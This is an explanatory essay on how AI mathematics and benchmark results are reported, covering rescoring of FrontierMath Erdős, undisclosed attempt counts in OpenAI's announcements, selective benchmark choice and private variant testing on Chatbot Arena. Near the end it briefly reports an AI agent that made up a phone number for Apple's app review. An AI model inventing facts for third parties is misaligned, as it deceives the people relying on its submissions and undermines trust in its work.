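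Scores under the July and August rules therefore come from different questions and different conditions. To make them comparable, the team would need to run some of the same models on the old and new editions under the same conditions. Comparing the average scores of each month's current models would mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

### Numbering the versions

Version numbers help readers tell which scores are comparable. When Phan and colleagues finalized the questions for Humanity's Last Exam in April 2025, they kept the previous results on a separate list called "HLE-preview".

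A change in the harness can matter as much as a change in the problems. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath because models were increasingly running out before they finished. It gave the new setup its own version number but reran only some recent, high-scoring models. The remaining scores come from the smaller budget, so a jump in score from an old model to a new one could partly reflect the extra tokens.

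Correcting a problem can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Epoch AI found a mistake in the statement of a public FrontierMath problem that several models had solved as written. Their answers were wrong for the corrected version. Epoch AI did not change the old scores because it uses the public problems only as examples. On a scored problem, it would have had to either keep the credit for answers to the old version or rerun the models.

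### Removing solved problems

An unsolved problem has no solution for a model to memorise until someone solves it. By 29 October 2026, less than three months after Thomas Bloom selected the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them. Later models may train on those proofs, so Adamczewski and Bloom recommend leaving out every conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest.

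No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by then needed this adjustment. According to Epoch AI, the latest published training cutoff among these models was June 2026, before the first solution. All 68 conjectures are still a fair test for them. A model whose training data runs to November would have to be scored on the other 51.

Removing the solved conjectures can lower a model's score sharply. A model able to solve 20 of the 68 conjectures, including all 17 that others have solved, scores 29% on the full set but only 6% on the remaining 51, where it solves three. The covariance identity gives the same fall of 23.5 points when the covariance between keeping a problem and solving it, about −0.176, is divided by the share of problems kept, 0.75.

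Suppose model A was tested before any of the solutions appeared, and a newer model B has to take the shorter test. Nobody can now measure how B would have done on the 17 problems without seeing the published proofs.

| | 17 solved problems | 51 remaining problems | All 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 17 | 3 (6%) | 20 (29%) |
| Model B | 7 | 5 (10%) | 12 (18%) |

Model B outscores model A by 10% to 6% on the same 51 problems. A's published score of 29% came from a different test, so comparing it with B's 10% would make B look far weaker. Evaluators can calculate A's new score from its stored results without running the model again.

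However, A would still lead by nearly 12 points on the original set. The remaining 51 conjectures aren't a random sample of the 68, since they are the ones that no one who tried them that autumn could solve. B's score on them is therefore weak evidence of how it would have done on the full set. If a model solved 5 of the 51, its score on the original 68 could be anywhere from 7% to 32%, depending on how many of the other 17 it could have solved unaided.

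When evaluators rescore the official launch results on the remaining 51 problems, all five models score zero, so the results no longer distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra falls from 3% because the two conjectures it solved are among the 17 removed. Earlier models will always score zero if builders remove every problem that anyone has solved. If a later model solves three of the 51, that will show progress, but evaluators won't be able to tell how much from the earlier zeros.

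Removing solved problems can also have the same effect as screening out problems that a panel of models can solve, with the solvers as the panel. OpenAI's October release of proofs settled many of the 17 conjectures. If evaluators remove those problems, later models with the same strengths as the system behind the release would probably lose more than other models, because they would have solved more of them.

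A newer model could still learn from the proofs of solved conjectures after those conjectures are removed from the set. For example, seven of the original conjectures concern Sidon sets, and a published method for one could help with another. Using that method would be ordinary research for a mathematician, but an earlier model didn't have it, so part of the newer model's gain on the remaining problems might come from the published work rather than greater ability.

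Bloom could bring the set back to 68 by choosing 17 new conjectures. They would have to be as important as the ones he chose in August, when he had already taken his first choices from the problems open on his site. Any replacements from that list would also have remained unsolved after the same autumn of attempts. Scores on the new set would need their own version number, and evaluators would have to run the older models on all 17 replacements, at up to $300 per attempt.

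## Reporting which problems were solved and which were not

OpenAI's October release contained results on 372 problems and settled many of the 17 solved Erdős conjectures. To judge a model from such a list, readers also need to know how many other problems the company tried without success. The attempted set is every problem that someone tried a system on, solved or not, and its size is the denominator of any success rate. Benchmark builders fix the problems before they run a model, so this number is known, but a developer announcing solved problems can choose whether to disclose it.

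The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that much of the public evidence suffers from severe reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not". The essay is based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had quoted him describing the models' record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

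Tao says reports also often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He sums up the debate about AI and mathematics in a deliberately vague conjecture that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some supervision, complete some research tasks in some fields with some rate of success. A typical announcement specifies the tool, task and field but not the expense, supervision or success rate, so people with opposite views of AI can cite the same result.

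Adamczewski and Bloom add that developers rarely try different models on the same problems, so readers can't tell from announcements which model is better or when models first became able to solve a problem. They built FrontierMath Erdős partly to supply this information. Its fixed protocol addresses everything on the list except prior literature. A model may solve an open problem by recombining known techniques, and experts may need a long time to judge how much of a proof is new.

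### Ten selected results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra had found results on ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that there had been no progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions and solutions to three Erdős problems. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument.

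OpenAI calls the ten "a selection" and does not say how many problems it tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked the same day that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 50% if OpenAI tried 20 problems and 1% if it tried 1,000. The actual rate could be higher, since OpenAI may have chosen not to include other successes.

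The cost is also hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices, which is about $200 per problem. Willison read the figure as a limit of $2,000 per problem. Either way, the figure covers only the problems the model solved. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* quotes an expert who made this objection and added that OpenAI had not said how much time, staff and energy the unsuccessful attempts had taken.

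Growth in the number of solved problems doesn't show how much ability has grown unless the developer also reports how many problems it tried. OpenAI announced one result in May, ten in August and 372 in October. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, also mentioned more than 100 solved problems, from a model that the company had begun training on 28 August. The later model may well be much stronger, but OpenAI may also have tried far more problems in October than in August, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

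### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

The October release was much closer to a proper report. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on the 372 problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that, according to the company, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. For those results, this largely answers the questions about human help and repeated attempts.

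*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 5.9% of the 4,000 problems attempted. The special cases number about 100 and add 2.5 points. The remaining tenth presumably consists of weaker kinds of progress. A single combined rate of 9.3% (372 of 4,000) hides these differences, as well as whether each special case is a substantial result or a minor one.

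Counting manuscripts instead of problems would give 18%, since there are almost two manuscripts per problem. Manuscripts also depend on one another. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error in one paper invalidated its argument and the construction that two other papers relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. They found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results on 10 October. In November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, put the share at about 45% of the papers.

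The 9.3% success rate can't be applied to mathematics as a whole, because OpenAI didn't draw the problems at random. Its standard error is less than half a percentage point, but the rate depends on which problems the company put on the list. With the same model and the same proofs, leaving out 2,000 problems of which the model solved only 20 would have raised the rate to 17.6%, while adding 4,000 problems that were far too hard for it would have lowered the rate to under 5%.

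OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that accompanied the release, refers readers to statistics on the number of problems attempted but does not explain how the company chose those problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a higher figure of 45% from an earlier announcement. A shorter list of problems picked as promising would give a higher rate than a long list compiled with less care, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse or that the earlier figure was wrong. The two rates can't be compared without the selection rules.

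Even a random sample of all published open problems would leave out much of what mathematicians do, because somebody has already stated each problem precisely and judged it worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the right statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. A model's success rate on 4,000 finished statements doesn't measure its ability to discover the right statement.

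The compute figure covers fewer problems than the success rate. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. This average leaves out the roughly 3,600 problems with nothing to report. If each of those also took three hours, the company used about 32 hours of computing for every result and 51 for every full solution. Failures may well take longer than successes, because a system usually stops when it finds a proof and otherwise continues until its budget runs out.

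### Attempted sets that someone else compiled

Researchers can avoid choosing the denominator by attempting every problem on an existing list. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues did this with the 353 Erdős statements already formalized in Lean, and their agent resolved nine. Because the researchers didn't pick the problems or leave out the failures, readers know that the 2.5% refers to the whole list.

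Even with a fixed list, people can disagree about what counts as one problem, because some of the 353 statements are parts or variants of the same problem. The agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and proved only a variant of problem 138, so Bloom's website still lists both as open. Depending on the counting rule, the agent's total is nine statements, seven problems, or the four problems it resolved unambiguously. A success rate based on either of the last two totals should be calculated from the number of problems on the list instead of the number of statements.

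In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), researchers used Google's Gemini to work through 700 conjectures marked as open on the same website and reported progress on 13. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature that the website had missed. Without a literature search, the researchers would have counted 13 new solutions (1.9% of the 700) instead of five (0.7%). Finding a forgotten proof is useful to mathematicians, but it is a different ability from producing a new one.

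The denominator in the Gemini study has the same fault as the numerator. If the literature also contains solutions to some of the other 687 conjectures, fewer than 700 were really open. Correcting for this would change the rate very little, but it would matter more on a list where a large share of the "open" problems had forgotten solutions. Obscure problems are the most likely to have them.

| Release | Problems tried | Who chose them | Reported outcome | Share |
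|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not disclosed | OpenAI, which also selected the results | Results on 10 problems | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | OpenAI, by rules its post does not explain | Solutions or progress on 372; three manuscripts withdrawn | 9.3%, or 5.9% for full solutions |
| Formal search of Erdős statements | 353 | Volunteers who had translated them into Lean | 9 statements resolved, from 7 problems | 2.5% |
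| Gemini on Erdős conjectures | 700 | The website's list of open problems | 13 addressed, 8 of them already solved in the literature | 0.7% for new solutions |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | Bloom, for importance and difficulty | 2 conjectures resolved | 3% |

The last column can't be used to rank the systems. The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were deliberately chosen to be hard, while many of the 700 were obscure problems that few people had tried. The systems also differ in age, budget and form of answer.

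### What the extra attempts cost

A success rate also depends on the number of attempts at each problem. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures in the official run, at a cost of about $20,000. Including Epoch AI's further attempts with larger budgets, it solved five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

That is about $10,000 per solved conjecture in the official run and $44,000 over all attempts. The further attempts cost roughly $200,000 and produced only two new solutions, at about $100,000 each. The official run had already produced the third additional solution, the disproof of problem 1, but it didn't count because it cost more than $300.

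Adamczewski and Bloom also list the cost of every successful attempt, so readers can see what a less careful report could have looked like.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cheapest success | Most expensive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 | $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 | $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 | $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | $617 |

The cheapest successful attempts, one for each of the five conjectures, cost $1,586 in total. Someone who published only those five proofs could truthfully say that the model had settled five important Erdős problems for about $1,600 of computing, but that is less than 1% of the actual spending. All 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2%, and the rest of the money went on attempts that found nothing. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for its ten August results was also a cost of finding the solutions,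 though its total spending could have been much closer to that figure than Epoch AI's total was to the cost of its successes.

The $20,000 figure matches the cost of the official run if every failed attempt stopped at the $300 limit. But Epoch AI metered the model at the wrong price, so the failed attempts actually used $545 to $572 each, and the run must have cost over $35,000.

The same attempts give different success rates depending on how they are counted. The official rate is 3%. Counting a conjecture as solved if any attempt succeeded, as pass@k does, gives 5 of 68, or 7.4%. Averaging each conjecture's share of successful attempts gives 4.7%, which is closer to what a user could expect from one try with these larger budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom warn against treating the results of the additional attempts as a benchmark score, partly because some conjectures got more attempts than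 others. Concentrating attempts on the conjectures that looked most promising would raise the 7.4% without improving the model.

Repeated runs gave some information that a single run could not. The six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also used three, so the model's success on those two conjectures did not depend on one lucky idea. The model succeeded in only one of three attempts on each of problems 548 and 571, so a second official run might have given a different result for them.

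### When people pick the best attempt

OpenAI reported its failures more openly in February 2026, when First Proof published its first ten problems. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran an internal model on all ten and released an attempted proof for each. It thought at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Readers could therefore see every problem, including those the model had probably failed to solve.

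For some problems, the published proof was the best of a few, chosen by people, and the full list of attempts was not available. Suppose a model proves a result correctly in 30% of attempts, and an expert picks one proof out of three. The published proof will be correct about 66% of the time if the expert can always tell correct proofs from wrong ones, and 30% of the time if the expert can't tell them apart at all. A reader who sees only the published proof can't separate the model's contribution from the expert's.

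OpenAI's own experts first believed the proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed their minds after reading First Proof's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Choosing the best of several proofs favours the most convincing one, and models can write convincing proofs that are wrong.

The company was also still training the model that week. The model solved two of the problems at first and at least three more as training continued, so the five correct proofs came from successive versions, and no single version necessarily solved all five. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier, and they asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. First Proof's rules excluded mathematical input from people, but outsiders can't easily tell how much a request for more detail helps a model repair a gap.

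OpenAI described all of this itself and admitted that "our process was not as clean as we would like". It asked the organisers for a more rigorous test, and the organisers ran the systems themselves in the second batch. A full account like the February post is worth writing even after an untidy experiment, because readers then know that "at least five of ten" means five with retries, several versions of the model and some human selection, and they can discount the result accordingly.

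### What a single proof establishes

A correct proof is still correct even if a system failed on thousands of other problems, so one success is enough to show that the system can do something. Epoch AI says that the announced results work as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

Selective reporting does less damage here than in fields like drug testing. If a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, one of them is likely to show a statistically significant benefit by chance, and publishing only that trial would mislead readers. Chance almost never produces a valid proof of a hard theorem. The 372 results would contain the same mathematics whether OpenAI had tried 400 problems or 400,000, and the number tried doesn't matter to someone who needs one of the theorems. Tao doesn't use the missing failures to deny that AI can do mathematics,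 and in the rest of his essay he assumes that it will soon manage a reasonable fraction of research tasks.

Unlike reporting bias, some of his other complaints do affect a claim based on a single success. If a mathematician suggested the decisive idea, the proof shows what the model and that mathematician can do together. If the argument was already in an obscure paper, the proof shows that the model can find and use such papers. A success after very many attempts still shows a capability, but it is a capability of the whole process, including the budget and the method of picking out the correct attempt.

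Correct proofs can be easy or hard to pick out. When a model writes its proofs in Lean, a computer rejects the failures, so a low success rate wastes only computing time. Proofs in ordinary prose have to be read by people. Suppose a system always submits a plausible proof, one in ten is correct, and a specialist needs two days to referee each. Every correct result then takes an average of 20 days of expert work, and the specialist might prefer to work on the problem directly. A system that solved the same number of problems but reported failure on the rest would be far more useful.

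Readers can't estimate how often a model will succeed from ten selected successes. They need to know how many problems it attempted and how many it solved. A mathematician deciding whether to spend $300 on an attempt needs a success rate on similar problems, and so does anyone comparing two models or measuring a year's progress.

### What a report should disclose

In September 2026, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid. The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received over 600 replies.

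AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's release. The group asks companies to explain how they came to use AI on each problem they solve. It also asks companies that release many results at once to publish how many problems of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve, and how they chose the problems. OpenAI says it drew on these recommendations.

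| What AGMAI asks for | What OpenAI provided in October |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| The prompts | For ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | For ten results |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours per result |
| A formal proof, or a statement of how far formalisation has got | Lean proofs for 42% of the results by 10 October, with more to follow |
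| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempted problems |
| How the company chose the problems | Not explained in its post |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, while it looks for alternatives |

"Comparable difficulty" is the weak point in AGMAI's request, because a company can decide afterwards which failures were comparable. A total for all the problems tried avoids that judgement, but it mixes famous conjectures with minor questions. The best solution is a complete list of the attempted problems with the outcome of each. Readers could calculate a separate success rate for each field, decide how to count partial results, and exclude problems that turned out to have old solutions. Other researchers could try their own models on the same list.

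The list should also give the number of attempts at each problem, the budget for each attempt, and the rule for stopping. A company that kept trying until it succeeded has a different result from one that stopped after a single attempt. The total cost should include failed attempts. If people suggested strategies, corrected intermediate steps or chose between proofs for some problems, the report should identify those problems.

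AGMAI also wants companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the same ideas independently. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, similarly asks individual mathematicians to include a section in their papers disclosing the tools and computing resources they used, and to say when they can't properly trace the sources of an idea. These rules apply to papers, and a failed attempt seldom leads to a paper. Tao suggests new venues for negative and partial results. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends curated repositories and publication formats that can accommodate databases. These could also hold records of failed attempts.

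Outsiders can check the model's proofs but not its number of failures, because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it attempted about 4,000 problems or that the company hadn't tried and dropped another list before. AGMAI opposes testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use, and has asked companies to stop. Companies that continue could at least register their list of problems with an independent body before the run starts. If they don't want to reveal their targets, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file later. This would prove that the list existed before the results, but not that it was the only list, so the independent body would also have to record how many lists each company registered and publish the outcome for every one.

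## Choosing which scores to publish

An established benchmark has a fixed, public number of problems, but developers still choose which benchmarks to mention, which version of the model to test and how much computing to allow. A launch announcement usually gives the resulting scores but not the ones other choices would have produced.

### Which benchmarks appear in announcements

*SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a test of software design, also surveys the public coding benchmarks in 39 model releases from six developers between October 2025 and October 2026. The releases mentioned 26 benchmarks in total, and the average release reported four or five. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, appeared in 34 releases and SWE-bench Pro in 20, while 14 benchmarks appeared in the releases of only one developer. Those 14 made up 29 of the 173 mentions, so readers could compare most published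 coding scores with at least one competitor's.

Developers have more benchmarks to choose from when all subjects are included. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025.

A developer may omit a benchmark score for reasons other than poor performance. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The best models score near the maximum on both, so low scores are unlikely to explain the omission. Cost and marketing can also lead a developer to omit a benchmark. Developers sometimes keep reporting benchmarks after they saturate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial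 releases from April 2025 to March 2026, eight of which reported MMLU or MMLU-Pro.

Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results can make one model look better than an equally good one. Suppose two models are equally good on average, and the gap between their scores varies independently across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer runs both models on 20 benchmarks and publishes the four most favourable results, its model will appear to lead by about 4 points on average, even if all four scores are accurate.

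Readers can partly protect themselves from selective reporting by ignoring benchmarks that only one developer reports. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar rule, checking only benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five release reports. In the coding survey, a two-developer rule would leave 12 of the 26 benchmarks. The rule wouldn't reveal a benchmark that every developer leaves out because all the models do badly on it.

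### The best of many noisy scores

Publishing the highest score among several equally good versions of a model on average overstates their ability. The size of this bias depends on the number of versions and on how much their scores vary by chance.

Suppose 27 equally good versions have independent, normally distributed scores. The chance that all 27 fall below a given level is the chance that one does, raised to the 27th power. The chance for all 27 is 50% when each version has a 97.5% chance of falling below the level, which is then 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score averages slightly more, at about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.

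Real versions differ in quality as well as luck. If true quality and chance each contribute a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 14. The best of 27 will then score about 28 points above the average, and roughly half of that lead will come from chance. Testing the chosen version again would remove that half, so a developer can avoid the bias by using one set of results to choose a version and publishing its results from a new test.

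### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it about 64% of the time, ignoring ties.

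Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the scores they wanted. The researchers collected random match-ups between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

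The lead authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They could not see the private variants' ratings, so they estimated the benefit with a simulation and two live experiments.

The simulation does not reliably estimate the size of the gain. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the detailed description gives about 50 points from 20. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily and that the simulated gain follows from that choice.

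In the first live experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the ratings don't show that the copies differ. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who may publish the higher rating benefits from such noise.

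The second experiment used two variants of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did like one variant more than the other.

LMArena estimates the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports a figure of that size, since a rating has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents.

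| Equally good variants tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points |

An excess of 13 points corresponds to winning about 52% of the time against an equal opponent, but it could still move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

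LMArena also says that the bias soon disappears because people keep voting after a model's release. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena plans to mark the released model's rating as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. But if the earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias only to about 7. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the bias immediately. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules that make every tested variant's score public and limit developers to testing about three variants at a time.

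The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. LMArena says it published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer can submit variants if there is capacity, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues say Cohere's private variants on the main leaderboard were part of their own experiments, and they suspect that only some developers knew they could test privately.

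A larger issue is what developers select for. According to The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people. But the improvement may not carry over to other uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would have changed.

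The tested variant may also differ from the released one. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, describes how Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality" that users could not get. Even an accurate rating of that version could have been a poor guide to the model users downloaded.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a later interview with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Reporting results this way can produce a set of scores that no single model achieved. If one variant scores 60% in mathematics and 50% in programming, and another scores 50% and 60%, publishing the better score in each subject gives 60% in both.

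### The two scores of o3

The amount of computation used can change a score far more than the choice between similar variants. In December 2024, OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI had funded and whose problems it could mostly see. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the result to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation on each problem.

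OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own results, in which the released model solved about 10% of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana, but people remembered the headline figure. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, so o3 was at least five times as successful as they were by the lower score and more than twelve times by the headline figure.

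Epoch AI said the gap might exist because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different version of the benchmark. One version from November 2024 had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a February 2025 version with 290. Candid.Technology reports that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and practical use, so its results could differ from the December demonstration.

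The change of problems probably explains little. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer as saying that about 40% of the problems models had solved by then were from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3. Tiers 1, 2 and 3 made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the November 2024 set. If the problems o3 solved in December had the same mix as those in Glazer's figures, an overall score of 25% implies that it solved 40% of Tier 1, 25% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3.

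Weighting those rates by the February proportions of 20%, 40% and 40% gives an overall score of 22%. The new mix of tiers would account for about 3 of the 15 points. Harder problems within each tier could also contribute, but most of the gap must come from the model, the harness or the budget.

This breakdown implies that nine tenths of the solved problems behind the original 25% would have come from the two easier tiers. Glazer thought that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, relied on shortcuts instead of real mathematical understanding. People who took the announcement to mean that o3 could do a quarter of research mathematics misunderstood both the problems and the budget.

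OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for the smaller o3-mini were even further apart, at 32% and 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives a third score, 20%, for eight tries at each problem. Any of the three could be right for some purpose. A user who can get only the public model needs Epoch AI's score, while someone asking what the technology can do with a large budget would want OpenAI's.

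Current models have far surpassed both of o3's scores. In tests by Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half the problems in the old version of Tiers 1 to 3, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 87% on the corrected version.

### Publicised and unpublicised benchmarks

If developers regularly tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or advertise only those on which their models do well, models should look stronger on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this with their "Rosetta Stone" method, which puts models and benchmarks on a common scale. They counted a benchmark as publicised if at least one of eight major developers had reported a score on it. They compared nine publicised benchmarks with ten unpublicised ones, all created since 2024.

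They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups. To connect the two scales, they put one benchmark in both groups, then repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks. Estimates from the publicised group were 0.12 units higher on average. Leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals less than three months of progress.

Ho and colleagues then divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark. On average, 22% of the random divisions gave a gap at least as large as the observed one, with a range of 10% to 37% depending on which benchmark was shared. The observed gap was therefore only a little larger than expected by chance.

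This is reasonable evidence against a large, general distortion, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate one. If the random gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, the real gap would have needed to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant.

The method would also miss a gain that all models share. If every developer's training raised scores on a publicised benchmark by a similar amount, the calculation would rate that benchmark as easier and leave the models' estimated capabilities almost unchanged. It can detect inflation only if some models benefit more than others, and even then averaging across models obscures a single developer's behaviour. If one model in eight looked half a unit stronger on publicised benchmarks and the rest showed no difference, the average gap would be only 0.06 units.

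The definition of "publicised" weakens the comparison further. A benchmark that appeared in one developer's announcement counts as publicised for every model, including those from developers who had shown no interest in it. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without reporting the score.

Most importantly, the test depends little on announced scores. Epoch AI ran FrontierMath itself, so its data contained its own measurement of the released o3, and the gap between 10% and 25% could not affect the result. Outsiders also produced many of the other scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses many of the same benchmarks, lists developers as the source for two old ones, TriviaQA and WinoGrande, but outside leaderboards for newer ones such as Terminal-Bench and WeirdML. The data did not include ratings from Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested its 27 variants.

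Ho and colleagues also used the highest score when their sources gave results for a model under several settings. To check for selective reporting directly, researchers would have to compare each announced score with an independent run of the released model on the same problems, and record the budget for both. Each developer's average difference would then include the effects of variants and budgets, which the comparison of benchmark groups largely leaves out.

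## Judging what a result shows about capability

People use published scores to support four kinds of claim: that a model can do something at all, that it succeeds at a certain rate, that it is better than another model, or that progress is fast or slow. A score can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another. Rewriting an announcement as just one of these kinds of claim, with the problems, harness and budget named, makes it easier to test.

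| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | One verified success, and a record of the help and budget the model had | How often the check would accept a wrong answer |
| It succeeds at this rate | Results on every attempted problem, from a population someone has described | A confidence interval, widened if problems are related |
| It is better than another model | Results for both models on the same problems under the same conditions | A paired test, then the mixture formula |
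| Progress is fast or slow | Results for older and newer models on the same problems | The gain in ability instead of percentage points |

### Whether a model can do something at all

One verified success is enough to show that an AI system can do a task, and the task doesn't have to represent any wider group. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it. A person had to step in once, when the agent forgot where some credentials were. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review.

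The experiment shows that an agent can publish an app with one reminder from a person, but not how often an agent would manage this. Kapoor and colleagues warn against inferring a success rate from a single success.

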